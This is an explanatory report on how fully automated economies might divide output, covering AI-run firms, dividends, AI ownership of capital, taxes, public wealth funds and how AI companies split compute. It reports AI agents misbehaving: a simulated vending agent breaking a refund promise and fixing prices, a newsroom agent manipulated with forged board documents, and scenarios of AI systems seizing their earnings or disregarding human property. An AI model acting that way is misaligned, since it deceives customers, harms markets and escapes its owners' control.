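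*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, applies the argument to AI systems. A company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a rival tells its AI not to get caught. The rival's AI has more options, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws on Hendrycks's argument and lists the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, pass on their characteristics and multiply at different rates. AI systems could meet all three. Neither work is mainly about dividends, and an AI that cheats customers might still pay its shareholders well.

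### AI agents that have run businesses

The selection argument assumes that companies will let AI make their investment decisions. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push them to do so, because AI will eventually decide faster and better than people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI.

So far, AI agents have run only very small businesses. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had the model Claude run a shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. Claude found suppliers and set prices but lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to anyone who asked, and ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15. Later that year, newer models with better tools mostly avoided weekly losses.

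A similar machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom lost more than $1,000 in a few weeks. Journalists talked it into giving away its stock, including a PlayStation, and used forged board documents to override the AI agent acting as its chief executive. People could easily control this business without owning it.

AI agents have done much better in simulations. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 on average in a simulated year of running a vending machine. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize its bank balance. It promised a customer a refund and never sent it, and in a version with competitors it arranged to fix prices. Hendrycks expects competition to reward this kind of behavior, although real customers and regulators might have punished it.

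None of these agents had to decide how much profit to pay out. A model told to maximize its bank balance has no reason to pay a dividend, so payouts by the first AI-run companies will probably depend on the goals people give them.

### Would companies that pay less win?

Keeping more profit helps a company grow only if it invests the money well. The oil companies Jensen described kept plenty of cash and wasted much of it. In the standard example, a company that reinvests 98 percent of its output but wastes half of that investment grows by 24 percent a year, slightly less than one that reinvests 50 percent and wastes nothing. Bad investment would matter less under full automation if there were always more useful machines to build, but it would become a problem again once land or energy ran short.

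Companies can also grow with outside money. If shareholders put all their dividends into new shares, a company that pays out half of its output can grow as fast as one that keeps everything. A reliable record of payouts might attract investors. Consumption slows an economy's growth, and a company's dividend policy affects that growth only to the extent that it changes how much people consume.

Paying people doesn't have to make a company fall further and further behind, either. Suppose a company with 100 machines promises people 14 units a year, a fifth of its initial output, and reinvests the rest. A rival pays nothing. The company's capital after t years is

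K = 23.3 + 76.7e^(0.6t)

It grows as if it had set aside 23 machines to supply people and let the other 77 multiply at full speed. In the long run it is 23 percent smaller than its rival, but the gap never gets wider than that. If the payments rose by 25 percent a year, it would end up 40 percent smaller. In general, payments that start at D and grow at the rate h cost a company with initial capital K₀ a fraction

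D/((r − h)K₀)

of its eventual size, as long as h is below the net return r. Selection therefore works strongly against promises of a fixed share of output but only weakly against promises of a fixed or slowly rising amount. People could live very well on such payments, though they would still receive a shrinking share of the total.

Companies might also differ too little for selection to matter. If most of them used copies of the same few AI models, they might choose similar payouts. Hendrycks expects more variety, because users will give their systems different goals and limits. Uniformity could also be dangerous, because if a widely used model tended to retain too much profit, payouts would fall at every company using it at once, even without competitive pressure.

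Even when companies differ, imitation may not affect payouts, because a company can copy a rival's factory design and keep its own dividend. It would have a reason to copy the rival's payout policy too if size brought advantages, such as cheaper supplies or political influence, or if its directors judged their AI managers by how fast the company grew.

### Could customers and owners stop it?

A bakery can't ignore people, because people buy its bread. If too few companies made food, food prices would rise and profit-seeking companies would start making more. Consumer demand protects people only as long as they have money to spend. It also does little to restrain companies that sell machines to other companies, and the mix of industries that grows fastest makes nothing for consumers.

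People who own natural resources have a stronger position. *Mises Defeats the Robot Overlords* (Consulting by RPM, 2016), a reply to Alexander, argues that robots can't multiply without human approval if humans own the ore. If people rented out all natural resources, and those resources kept their current share of income, the rent would come to up to 5 percent of output. If people sold their mines instead, they would get a single payment and lose control of the ore.

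Shareholders could tell an AI manager to pay out more, or replace it. Replacing software might be much easier than replacing a chief executive, especially if several equally good systems were available. An AI would also have no need for a bigger salary or for senior jobs to give its staff, so one that followed its instructions might resist payouts less than the executives Jensen described.

However, shareholders may not want larger payouts. Jensen reports that oil companies' shares tended to fall when they announced more spending on exploration, while other industrial companies' shares tended to rise when they announced more investment. Share prices tend to fall when investors expect a company to invest badly, not simply because it retains earnings. In the standard example, a company earns 60 percent a year on whatever it keeps, so its shareholders would have little reason to want larger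 payouts for a long time.

Shareholders might complain too late about a company that will never pay out, because it can look exactly like one that plans to pay out in ten years. Growth has no value to owners if they can never consume any of the proceeds. Berkshire Hathaway paid no dividend for more than half a century after 1967, but its shareholders could still get cash by selling their shares to other investors. Shareholders as a group, however, can consume only what companies make for consumption, which would be nothing if every company reinvested everything.

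Owners' control could also weaken gradually. In Critch's story, boards are overwhelmed and can't judge what their companies are doing. An AI manager might unintentionally build a company that only it could run. In the takeover example, shareholders might then recover only 10 instead of 40 by dismissing the manager, so threatening to do so would secure much smaller payouts. A takeover wouldn't help if the buyer was another AI-run company that also kept its profits.

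### What the law requires

No major legal system treats an AI as a person who can own property. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director of a corporation to be human, and Britain requires at least one human director. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognizing AI systems as legal persons, and a 2025 bill in Ohio would bar AI systems from owning property or managing companies.

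These rules don't stop directors from approving whatever an AI recommends, and they don't cover some other kinds of organization. Wyoming has allowed algorithms to manage limited liability companies since 2021. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could found an American limited liability company, put software in charge through its operating agreement and then withdraw, leaving the company with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this.

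Even a company with human directors may ultimately have no human owner. A foundation controls the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk, and nobody owns the foundation. The people on its board decide how to use its money. If an AI made those decisions, the company's profits could accumulate without any person having a right to them.

A law requiring human ownership would protect people's income only if it also entitled owners to payouts, for example by requiring companies to distribute a minimum share of their profits. Countries might hesitate to adopt such a rule unless others did too. In one version of Critch's story, some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, and others have to follow or fall behind.

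### If AI systems keep what they earn

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, consider an economy in which AI systems control their own earnings. Managers might grant them this control to increase profits, or the AI systems might take it. The AI systems might become legal persons, sign contracts for their parent companies, act through human "puppets" or operate illegally. As long as AI systems respect human property, both they and people accumulate capital, but the human share of capital eventually shrinks toward zero. Inequality among people may fall at the same time, because the part of the economy that people still own grows more slowly and looks more like today's.

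A small fee could be enough to start this process. Suppose that in the standard example people own all the capital and consume half of its output. AI systems manage it, keep 5 percent of its net income as their own and reinvest everything. People's capital then grows by 22 percent a year, and the ratio of AI-owned to human-owned capital after t years is

0.079 × (e^(0.38t) − 1)

AI systems would own half of all capital after about 7 years and 90 percent after 12 or 13. If people consumed nothing and reinvested all their income after the fee, AI systems would take 23 years to own half.

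Growiec and colleagues expect the share of income that goes to AI software to eventually fall toward zero. Software is easy to copy, so chips and robots become the scarce input and their owners receive nearly all the income. Competition might therefore reduce the management fee to almost nothing. But this would come too late if AI systems had already used their early income to buy machines. In the example, if the fee ended after three years, they would still come to own half of all capital, only about a year later than otherwise.

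A ban on AI ownership might prevent this. The blog post *Dos Capital* objects that AI systems would find it hard to do business without property rights, and would end up with all the capital if they had them. The first claim seems too strong, because an AI can already trade on behalf of a company that owns the property and signs the contracts. The second depends on how much AI systems reinvest, since they would accumulate capital more slowly if they gave their income away or spent it on something other than growth.

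*Dos Capital* also doubts that people's property would stay safe. It describes a proposal to give AI systems property rights so that they have a stake in the legal system, but warns that they might agree to respect one another's property and seize people's. Growiec and colleagues think that competition for land, energy or minerals could lead AI systems to disregard human ownership. If people owned only 1 percent of all capital, AI systems would gain little by taking it, but people would have few resources to defend it.

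## Public claims on output: transfers, taxes and consumption

A government could claim part of an automated economy's output for its citizens, whoever owned or ran the companies. How much this slows growth depends on whether it reduces reinvestment or only the owners' consumption.

### What a transfer costs in growth

In the standard example, an owner with a curvature of 1.5 and a discount rate of 10 percent reinvests 62 percent of output and consumes 38 percent. Suppose the government takes 20 percent of output for people who consume all of it. If the 20 percent comes out of reinvestment, the reinvested share falls to 42 percent and growth falls from about 33 to 19 percent a year. Output then doubles every 3.6 years instead of every 2.1. If it comes out of the owner's consumption, the owner consumes 18 percent of output and growth doesn't change.

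It also matters whether the government promises people a share of output or a fixed standard of living. In both cases in the table, the economy starts with 100 machines and the transfer comes out of reinvestment.

| Year | Output with no transfer | Output, 20% share | Transfer, 20% share | Output, fixed 14 units | The 14 units as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 | 14 | 70 | 20% |
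| 5 | 372 | 185 | 37 | 245 | 5.7% |
| 10 | 1,980 | 487 | 97 | 1,180 | 1.2% |
| 20 | 55,700 | 3,390 | 678 | 32,400 | 0.04% |

Promising people a fixed amount and promising them 20 percent of output slow growth equally at first. The fixed amount soon stops affecting growth, as with the payouts of AI-run companies, but here it leaves the economy about 42 percent smaller than it would have been. The 20 percent share slows growth permanently, but by year 20 it pays people 48 times as much as the fixed amount. A smaller share would eventually pay even more. For example, a 10 percent share starts at half the amount but overtakes the 20 percent share after about ten years.

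Growiec and colleagues warn that a basic income fixed in money terms would quickly become irrelevant in a growing economy. They suggest tying it to output or to the capital stock. Another option is universal basic capital, which gives everyone an equal holding of capital that they can't sell. The income from this holding would rise automatically with the capital stock, whereas capital owners could lobby to make a basic income grow more slowly than output.

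### Taxes on capital and on consumption

A tax on capital income lowers growth because it reduces the return owners earn on saving. In the standard example, a 20 percent tax cuts the owner's return from 60 to 48 percent a year, and growth falls to (0.48 − 0.10)/1.5, or 25 percent.

A flat tax on consumption doesn't have this effect if the rate never changes. Consumption is taxed equally now and later, so owners gain nothing by consuming sooner. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) show in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that, in an AK economy, such a tax takes purchasing power from owners without changing their reward for saving. The table compares two taxes that pay for the same transfer.

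| Tax | Transfer, share of output | Owners' consumption | Reinvested | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 38.1% | 61.9% | 33% |
| 20% on net capital income | 17.1% | 32.4% | 50.5% | 25% |
| 82% on all consumption | 17.1% | 21.0% | 61.9% | 33% |

Two thirds of the capital tax comes out of what owners would have reinvested, while the consumption tax comes entirely out of what they would have consumed. However, the consumption tax rate has to be 82 percent, compared with the rate of about 37.5 percent that Korinek and Lockwood estimate could replace all current US taxes. At 82 percent, owners would have a strong reason to hide their consumption, for example by having a company buy their houses. If such problems limit the consumption tax, Korinek and Lockwood find that some tax on capital is worthwhile even though it slows growth.

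Capital taxes do more damage when returns are high because their effect compounds. At a 5 percent return, a 20 percent tax makes consumption ten years from now about 11 percent more expensive relative to consumption today. At a 60 percent return, the same tax makes it 3.3 times as expensive.

This compounding helps explain a well-known result from the mid-1980s. Kenneth Judd and Christophe Chamley separately concluded that the best tax rate on capital income is zero in the long run. In Judd's model this is true even if the government cares only about workers and gives them all the revenue. Suppose savers require a 4 percent return after tax, capital receives a third of income, and depreciation is 10 percent. A 20 percent tax raises the required pre-tax return to 5 percent, which shrinks the capital stock by about 10 percent and lowers wages by 3.4 percent. The revenue equals 3.3 percent of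 the new wages, so workers end up very slightly worse off even if they receive all of it.

Albrecht objects to Trammell and Patel's proposal for a steep, progressive tax on capital. He points out that even if every country taxed capital equally, savers could avoid the tax by saving less, and workers would pay for it through lower wages. The objection is a good one while people still work. Under full automation there are no wages to fall, and the drawback of the tax is slower growth.

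In 2020 Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning showed that the zero-tax result is much weaker than economists had thought. In Judd's model, the best long-run tax is positive and substantial if curvature is above 1. In that case, owners who expect higher taxes later save more now to protect their future consumption, so a government gains by promising to raise taxes over time. If curvature is below 1, the best tax falls to zero, but this may take centuries. In Chamley's model, the best tax can stay at the highest permitted rate forever. These results remove the main theoretical reason for ruling out capital taxes, but they don't give a tax rate for an automated economy, because the models include workers and falling returns.

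Trammell and Patel accept that a capital tax would do more harm under full automation than it does today, but they still favor it because a flat consumption tax would leave capital, and the power that comes with it, concentrated among very few people. They also doubt that governments can commit to a constant consumption tax. If owners expected the rate to rise from 50 to 100 percent over five years, delaying consumption would cost them almost 6 percent a year, so they would consume more before the increase. But a consumption tax should be harder to escape by moving abroad than a capital tax, because people care more about where they live than about where their capital is.

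Trammell and Patel also suggest requiring rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as US foundations must. This would stop the thriftiest owners' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's, but it would do so by making them consume what they would have reinvested.

### If AI systems own the capital

A consumption tax would raise little if AI systems owned the machines and spent their income on things that people don't consume. Korinek and Lockwood compare this situation to harvesting a growing tree, because people have to decide how much of the AI systems' capital to take each year and how much to leave to grow.

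If people's curvature is 1, they do best by taking a share of the capital each year equal to their discount rate, or about 4 percent. In the standard example, that would give them 5.7 percent of output and leave growth at 56 percent a year, as long as the AI systems spent nothing on their own goals. With a curvature of 1.5 and a discount rate of 10 percent, people would take about 27 percent of the capital each year, or 38 percent of output. A human owner with those preferences would consume the same amount, so growth would again be 33 percent.

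The result assumes that a higher tax doesn't make the AI systems spend more on their own goals. This is true in the model only because of the preferences it gives them. The result also assumes that people could still collect the tax.

### Land and inheritances

A tax on land doesn't slow growth, because owners can't respond by making less of it or moving it abroad. Korinek and Lockwood would also tax other things in fixed supply, such as radio spectrum and satellite orbits. But nobody would want to own land if the tax on it exceeded the rent it could earn. Owners of land and natural resources now receive at most about 5 percent of income, so taxing these resources could not pay for a transfer of 20 percent of output unless that share rose.

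Inheritance taxes probably discourage saving less than other taxes on capital. Trammell and Patel cite research suggesting that about half of bequests are money people had expected to live long enough to spend. The revenue would be modest. If a thirtieth of all capital passed to heirs each year, a 50 percent tax would raise 2.4 percent of output in the standard example. Growth would fall by about 1.7 percentage points if the government gave the money to people who consumed it, but would hardly change if the money went into a locked investment account for every newborn.

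### When AI could pay for a basic income

In *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, Nayebi (2025) calculates how productive AI must become to fund a basic income costing 11 percent of US GDP. In the model, AI gets better at tasks that machines can already do, and people still do the rest. If the government captures about 15 percent of the income from AI, as Nayebi assumes for the United States today, AI has to be roughly five to seven times as productive on those tasks as automation is now.

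Raising the government's share to 33 percent lowers the requirement to about 3.2 times. Taking all of the income would lower it only to about 1.5 times, by Nayebi's formula. If the government's share stayed at today's level, a smaller transfer of 5 percent of GDP would require AI to be 3.3 times as productive. Competition among AI companies makes the transfer harder to fund because it reduces their profits, but it also lowers prices, a benefit that Nayebi's threshold doesn't include.

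These thresholds are high because human labor still limits output in the model. Under full automation, nearly all income would come from capital. In the standard example, 15 percent of net capital income is about 13 percent of gross output, so today's rate of capture would be enough, and the main obstacle would be political.

### Would voters let a public fund grow?

A government that owns capital can pay people without taxing anyone, but voters have to resist spending down that capital. Norway has managed this for decades. It puts its oil revenue into a fund now worth about $2 trillion, and since 2001 its governments have followed a guideline to spend only the fund's expected real return, which they first set at 4 percent a year and lowered to 3 percent in 2017. Spending rose above the guideline during the financial crisis and the pandemic, and came back down afterward.

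The same principle would work badly at very high returns. Suppose a public fund owns 10 percent of all capital in the standard example and private capital grows by 33 percent a year.

| Fund spends each year | First payout, per 100 units of total capital | Fund's share of capital after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of its value (the whole return) | 6.0 | 0.4% |
| 27% | 2.7 | 10% |
| 3% | 0.3 | 54% |

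A fund that spent its whole 27 percent return each year would never grow, and would soon be a negligible part of the economy. A fund that spent 3 percent of its assets each year would own more than half of all capital within ten years, but voters would have to accept payouts that started at a ninth of the first fund's and took about nine years to catch up.

Alaska's experience suggests that voters are more willing to defend a payout than to wait for one. The state has put part of its oil revenue into a fund since the 1970s and has paid every resident a yearly dividend since 1982. In a 1999 advisory vote, about 83 percent of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. After oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 dividend roughly in half. The state supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature can set the amount annually, regardless of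 the formula in the law. Legislators have argued over it ever since, because Alaska has no income tax and the dividend competes with schools and other services for state money. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same as the first one in 1982 but worth less than a third as much after inflation.

Alaska's fund survived because the state constitution forbids spending the principal, but people's claim to the income rested on an ordinary law, which failed to protect it. Neither Alaskans nor Norwegians have had to turn down payouts from a fund that earned close to 60 percent a year.

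### Proposals in 2026

Several American politicians and AI companies now support some form of public ownership. PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026) describes the largest proposal, a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies and put the shares in a public fund. According to McNeal's *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands* (2026), the fund would be worth about $7 trillion, and an initial 5 percent annual dividend would pay everyone in the country $1,000. An independent commission would manage the fund and could block company decisions that hurt the public.

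Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the fund would also pay for housing and other public needs. The $1,000 payments alone would use up nearly all of a 5 percent payout, so this additional spending would require higher payouts or growth in the fund. The campaign group MoveOn supports the bill in its petition *Tell Congress*.

In theory, a one-time tax on existing capital doesn't discourage new investment. Korinek and Lockwood reason that taking half of all capital in an AK economy is equivalent to a permanent consumption tax of 100 percent, provided the government manages its half well. They add that such a levy looks like expropriation, and a government can't easily promise never to repeat it.

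President Trump has expressed interest in a milder version. In June 2026 he told reporters that he wanted the government to hold shares in leading AI companies and was open to sharing the returns with the public, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 鲍 in *美国版“AI全民红利”？*. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, notes that no legal mechanism for this exists, although the administration has already taken stakes in Intel and IBM.

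OpenAI called for a public wealth fund in April 2026. It has also proposed donating 1 to 5 percent of its equity to start one, and discussed the plan with White House officials for over a year, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. Five percent of a company worth $850 billion is about $125 per American. If the fund paid out 5 percent annually, each person would get about $6 a year.

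Critics disagree about what is wrong with these plans. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, warns that public ownership would merge government with the AI industry and could lead to mass surveillance. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies want a fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) argues that AI companies are too different from the industries that usually pay for sovereign wealth funds. This last criticism has some merit, since Norway's fund turned oil revenue into shares in thousands of companies, while Sanders's fund would start with shares in only a few.

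A senior South Korean presidential aide, Kim Yong-beom, has suggested a "citizen dividend" paid out of AI profits. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes in *AI 2040: Plan A* that governments cap the total production of robots and computing power, auction permits to build them, and pay the revenue to citizens. Unlike a tax, the cap would limit reinvestment directly. Once the cap was in place, auctioning the permits would not reduce growth any further, because their supply would be fixed, like that of land.

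As of October 2026, the American plans were still proposals, and Republicans in Congress were skeptical of Sanders's bill. Some Americans may benefit from AI shares sooner through their pensions. Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the largest public pension plans stand to gain from Anthropic long before any national fund exists.

### Could people without work enforce their claims?

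All of these claims depend on the state continuing to collect taxes and pay transfers. Governments now need workers to pay taxes and soldiers to follow orders, which gives ordinary people some power over the state. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could remove this power. They compare this to the "resource curse" in countries that depend on oil revenue, where rulers need little from their citizens and so have less reason to educate or listen to them.

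Evidence from oil states on whether resource wealth weakens democracy is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil exporters tend to be less democratic than similar countries. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and reported in 2011 that oil had not generally made them less democratic. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. Equatorial Guinea was a dictatorship before its oil boom, and most of its people stayed poor. These two cases suggest that institutions built before full automation would matter a great deal.

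Gulf monarchies such as Kuwait and Qatar show that people with limited political power can live well on a state's resource income. But their rulers may share that income partly to prevent unrest. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new benefits. A government with automated police and soldiers would have less to fear from unrest.

Trammell and Patel are more optimistic. They think redistribution could become easier while democracy lasts, because high taxes would no longer discourage work and voters see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. They also argue that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as from being needed in production, and that societies could deliberately keep some of that destructive power widely spread. A commenter who had worked on *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that biological weapons threaten people much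 more than they threaten a state run by machines. The commenter added that if such threats did work, rulers would have a reason to keep human populations small and under control. That reply seems right about violence, but it doesn't show that voting would stop working.

Retired people are the best evidence that governments might keep supporting people after full automation. Democracies pay them large pensions even though their labor isn't needed, partly because they vote in large numbers. Workers also support these pensions because they have retired parents and expect to retire themselves. Under full automation, nearly everyone would depend on public payments. They would form a huge majority of voters, but there would be no group of workers who could strike if a government ignored an election result.

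How much power people would need depends on what they claim. In the first table, a fixed standard of living takes 20 percent of output at the start but only 0.04 percent after twenty years, so rulers or owners might keep providing it out of mild goodwill or caution. If people instead claimed 20 percent of output every year, the share would not shrink, and they would have to be able to defend it for as long as the economy kept growing.

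## How AI companies split computing power between customers and development

AI companies already face a small version of the choice between consuming output and reinvesting it. Their main productive capital is computer chips, and a chip answering a customer's question can't help develop a better model at the same time. In 2025 OpenAI devoted about half its computing power to development, and Anthropic spent about 60 percent of its computing budget on development.

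### What the chips do

Companies serve customers by running a finished model on their requests, a process called inference. Development consists mainly of experiments to test new methods, a final training run to produce the model for release, and staff use of existing models to write code, monitor training and do other research work.

An AI company's split between serving customers and development only roughly resembles an economy's split between consumption and reinvestment. Companies also use customers' payments to buy more chips, so a company that served nobody would soon stop growing unless investors supported it. Customers can also invest with what they buy, as when an engineer uses a model to design a factory. Some development only keeps a company level with its rivals, much as replacing a worn-out machine keeps output from falling.

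### The best available figures

The table shows estimates by Epoch AI, which relied largely on press reports about the companies' finances.

| Company and year | Serving customers | Development | Share for development |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $1.8 billion | about $5 billion | about 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half (projected at $9 billion) | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $2.7 billion | $4.1 billion | 60% |

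The even split for OpenAI in 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The share OpenAI spent on development fell from 2024 to 2025, but the amount nearly doubled. For Anthropic, Epoch AI inferred the cost of serving customers from a reported gross margin of 40 percent on $4.5 billion of revenue.

No comparable split is available for Google. Even Google DeepMind's total computing power is uncertain, because Google also uses its chips for cloud customers and other products. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1.0 to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025, compared with about 1.7 million for OpenAI and 1.2 million for Anthropic.

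Final training runs use only a small part of development computing. Most of the rest goes to experiments and other research. Epoch AI estimates that final runs took about 12 percent at the Chinese company MiniMax in 2025, excluding its Hailuo models, which is a share close to OpenAI's.

Using AI to do research probably still takes a small share of computing power too. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). If 2,000 researchers averaged that much over 250 working days, they would use $1.2 billion worth a year, or about 2 percent of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026. The average may be higher than the median, but OpenAI valued this use at list prices, which exceed what the computing costs. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid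 AI progress, projected that the leading company would eventually use 5 to 10 percent of its computing power to run AI researchers, 35 percent for their experiments and about 20 percent for customers.

All the dollar figures show spending, and shares of spending can differ from shares of computing time. Suppose a company spends $5 billion on development under long-term contracts at $2 per chip-hour, and another $5 billion on serving customers at a short-term price of $4. Customers then account for half of the spending but only a third of the hours. An hour on a new chip also does more computation than an hour on an old one. The electric power of OpenAI's chips roughly tripled in 2025, while their computing power more than quadrupled.

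### Anthropic's 2026 accounts

Anthropic published its accounts in autumn 2026, before selling shares to the public. The quarterly figures below combine first-half totals from *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026), growth rates from *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026), and third-quarter totals from *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026).

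| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Share of revenue | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% | −$1.7 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | $1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% | −$0.6 billion |

These totals seem to include computing for both customers and development, but they don't separate the two. Their growth rates imply that Anthropic spent about $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025, which fits Epoch AI's estimate of $6.8 billion for both uses over the full year. Serving customers alone cost 60 percent of revenue in 2025, while all computing cost 57 percent in the first nine months of 2026, so serving must have become cheaper relative to revenue.

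Anthropic usually contracts for computing 12 to 18 months ahead, so it can't quickly cut its costs if sales disappoint. In the third quarter, demand instead exceeded what it had planned for, and it spent $5 billion on short-term computing at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. Strauss and O'Reilly want Anthropic to disclose how many tokens, or small pieces of text, it processes for customers and how much of its contracted capacity is in use. Without those figures, outsiders can't work out how it divides its chip-hours between customers and development.

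### A simple model of the split

Suppose a company has 100 chips that don't wear out, and it plans two years ahead. This year it assigns a share x of them to research and the rest to customers. Each chip that serves customers earns enough, after other costs, to buy m new chips. Next year all the chips serve customers, and each earns an amount proportional to x^ε, where ε measures the return to research. Next year's earnings are then proportional to

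[1 + m(1 − x)] × x^ε

The first factor is the number of chips the company will have, and the second is what each will earn. Their product is largest when

x = ε/(1 + ε) × (1 + m)/m

The table shows the best share for research.

| Effect of doubling research on next year's earnings per chip | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% more (ε = 0.1) | 27% | 18% | 14% |
| 15% more (ε = 0.2) | 50% | 33% | 25% |
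| 32% more (ε = 0.4) | 86% | 57% | 43% |

Higher returns to research raise the share of computing power that goes to research. Higher margins raise the share that goes to customers, because each chip serving them then earns enough to buy more new chips. Over a longer plan, both new chips and better models would keep producing returns, so the table shows the direction of these effects but not realistic shares.

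Competition can push the research share above the level that is best for the industry. Suppose m is 1 and ε is 0.2 when two companies improve their models equally. If only one improves its model, it also wins customers from the other, so its ε is 0.4. Each company then assigns 57 percent of its chips to research instead of 33 percent. Because both improve equally, neither wins customers from the other, and both earn about 5 percent less next year than if they had stayed at 33 percent. But if rivals could copy an improvement within weeks, a company would gain less from research and might do better to use more of its chips to serve customers.

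Anthropic's plans suggest that it expects high returns to research. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, its core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it says it will lose to rivals if the plan fails. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic told investors its models might soon make AI advance twice as fast as it did from 2018 to 2024, though it had not found that any existing model did so.

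### Training more to serve more cheaply

Training and serving can also substitute for each other. A company can train a small model on more data so that it performs as well as a larger one, and each answer then takes less computing. Or it can train less and have the model make several attempts at each problem. In Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, Erdil argues that this trade-off should keep spending on training and serving roughly equal.

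The argument starts from a rule of thumb that if a company uses ten times as much computing for training, it can serve customers at the same quality with about a tenth as much. A company that uses 1 unit for training and 100 for serving can switch to 10 and 10, which cuts the total from 101 to 20. In general, 1 percent more training saves about 1 percent of serving, so more training reduces the total as long as training uses less computing than serving.

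The trade-off may not be one for one. If multiplying training by 10^β lets a company divide serving by 10^α, total computing is lowest when

training share = α/(α + β)

For example, if using ten times as much computing power for training cuts the amount needed for serving customers by a factor of 100, α is 2 and β is 1, so a company with 300 units of computing power should use 200 for training and 100 for serving. One use would get ten times as much as the other only if the trade-off were extremely uneven.

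Erdil's example was OpenAI at a time when it generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. A typical model was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, and each took three times as much computing as a token generated for customers, so training a model and serving customers for a year used similar amounts of computing. The roughly even splits in 2025 compare serving with all development, not just final training runs, so they don't directly support the theory. If final training runs take only about a tenth of development computing, serving uses about ten times as much computing as those runs. The theory could still hold if many experiments also reduce the computing needed to run models. It could also fail because companies have used up the known ways to save computing on serving, or because they misjudge future demand.

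### How large the spending is

Larger companies own most of the chips. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $155 billion | $381 billion | $755 billion | $1,090 billion |
| Compared with US GDP | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |
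| Compared with US private fixed investment | 3.3% | 7.1% | 13.7% | 19.2% |

The comparison is approximate because the companies also build outside the United States and spend some of the money on warehouses and offices. Even so, the 2026 forecast is well above the peak of the late-1990s telecommunications boom, about 1.5 percent of GDP. It is also more than four times the generative AI industry's annualized revenue, which was about $175 billion in June 2026, according to Exponential View figures cited by Epoch AI. The companies have paid for much of the difference with money from their other businesses, such as advertising and retail. By October 2026, however, Alphabet and Meta were investing more than their operations brought in, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026).

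Wachter and Wachter calculate how much more productive AI must become for this spending to pay off. They assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced that loss, so the companies had $620 billion of capital. In their model, the best capital stock rises in proportion to productivity. The companies are expected to spend $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027, which has to pay for a larger stock and for wear on it. This implies that productivity rises by a factor of

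(2,452/620 + 1 − 0.25) ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.25) = 2.7

Capital would then reach about $1.67 trillion. Investors in the model require a return of 15 percent after depreciation, so this capital would have to earn about $670 billion a year before depreciation, compared with about $250 billion in 2022. If profits fall far short, the companies risk bankruptcy.

The factor of 2.7 measures what managers would have to believe, and they may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter point to the fiber-optic networks of the late 1990s, which had far more capacity than customers wanted. They also cite Dasgupta and Stiglitz's 1980 result that companies in a winner-take-all research race invest too much in total, because each hopes to win most of the market.

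In the same model, future investment depends heavily on further progress. If productivity makes no further jump by 2030, AI investment falls to about $440 billion a year, less than half of the 2027 estimate, and AI adds only 5 percent to GDP. Two more jumps of the same size would raise investment to $3.2 trillion a year and GDP by 58 percent. Wachter and Wachter give each of these outcomes a 25 percent chance, which they chose to represent maximum uncertainty and did not estimate from data.

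### Investing more than the sector earns

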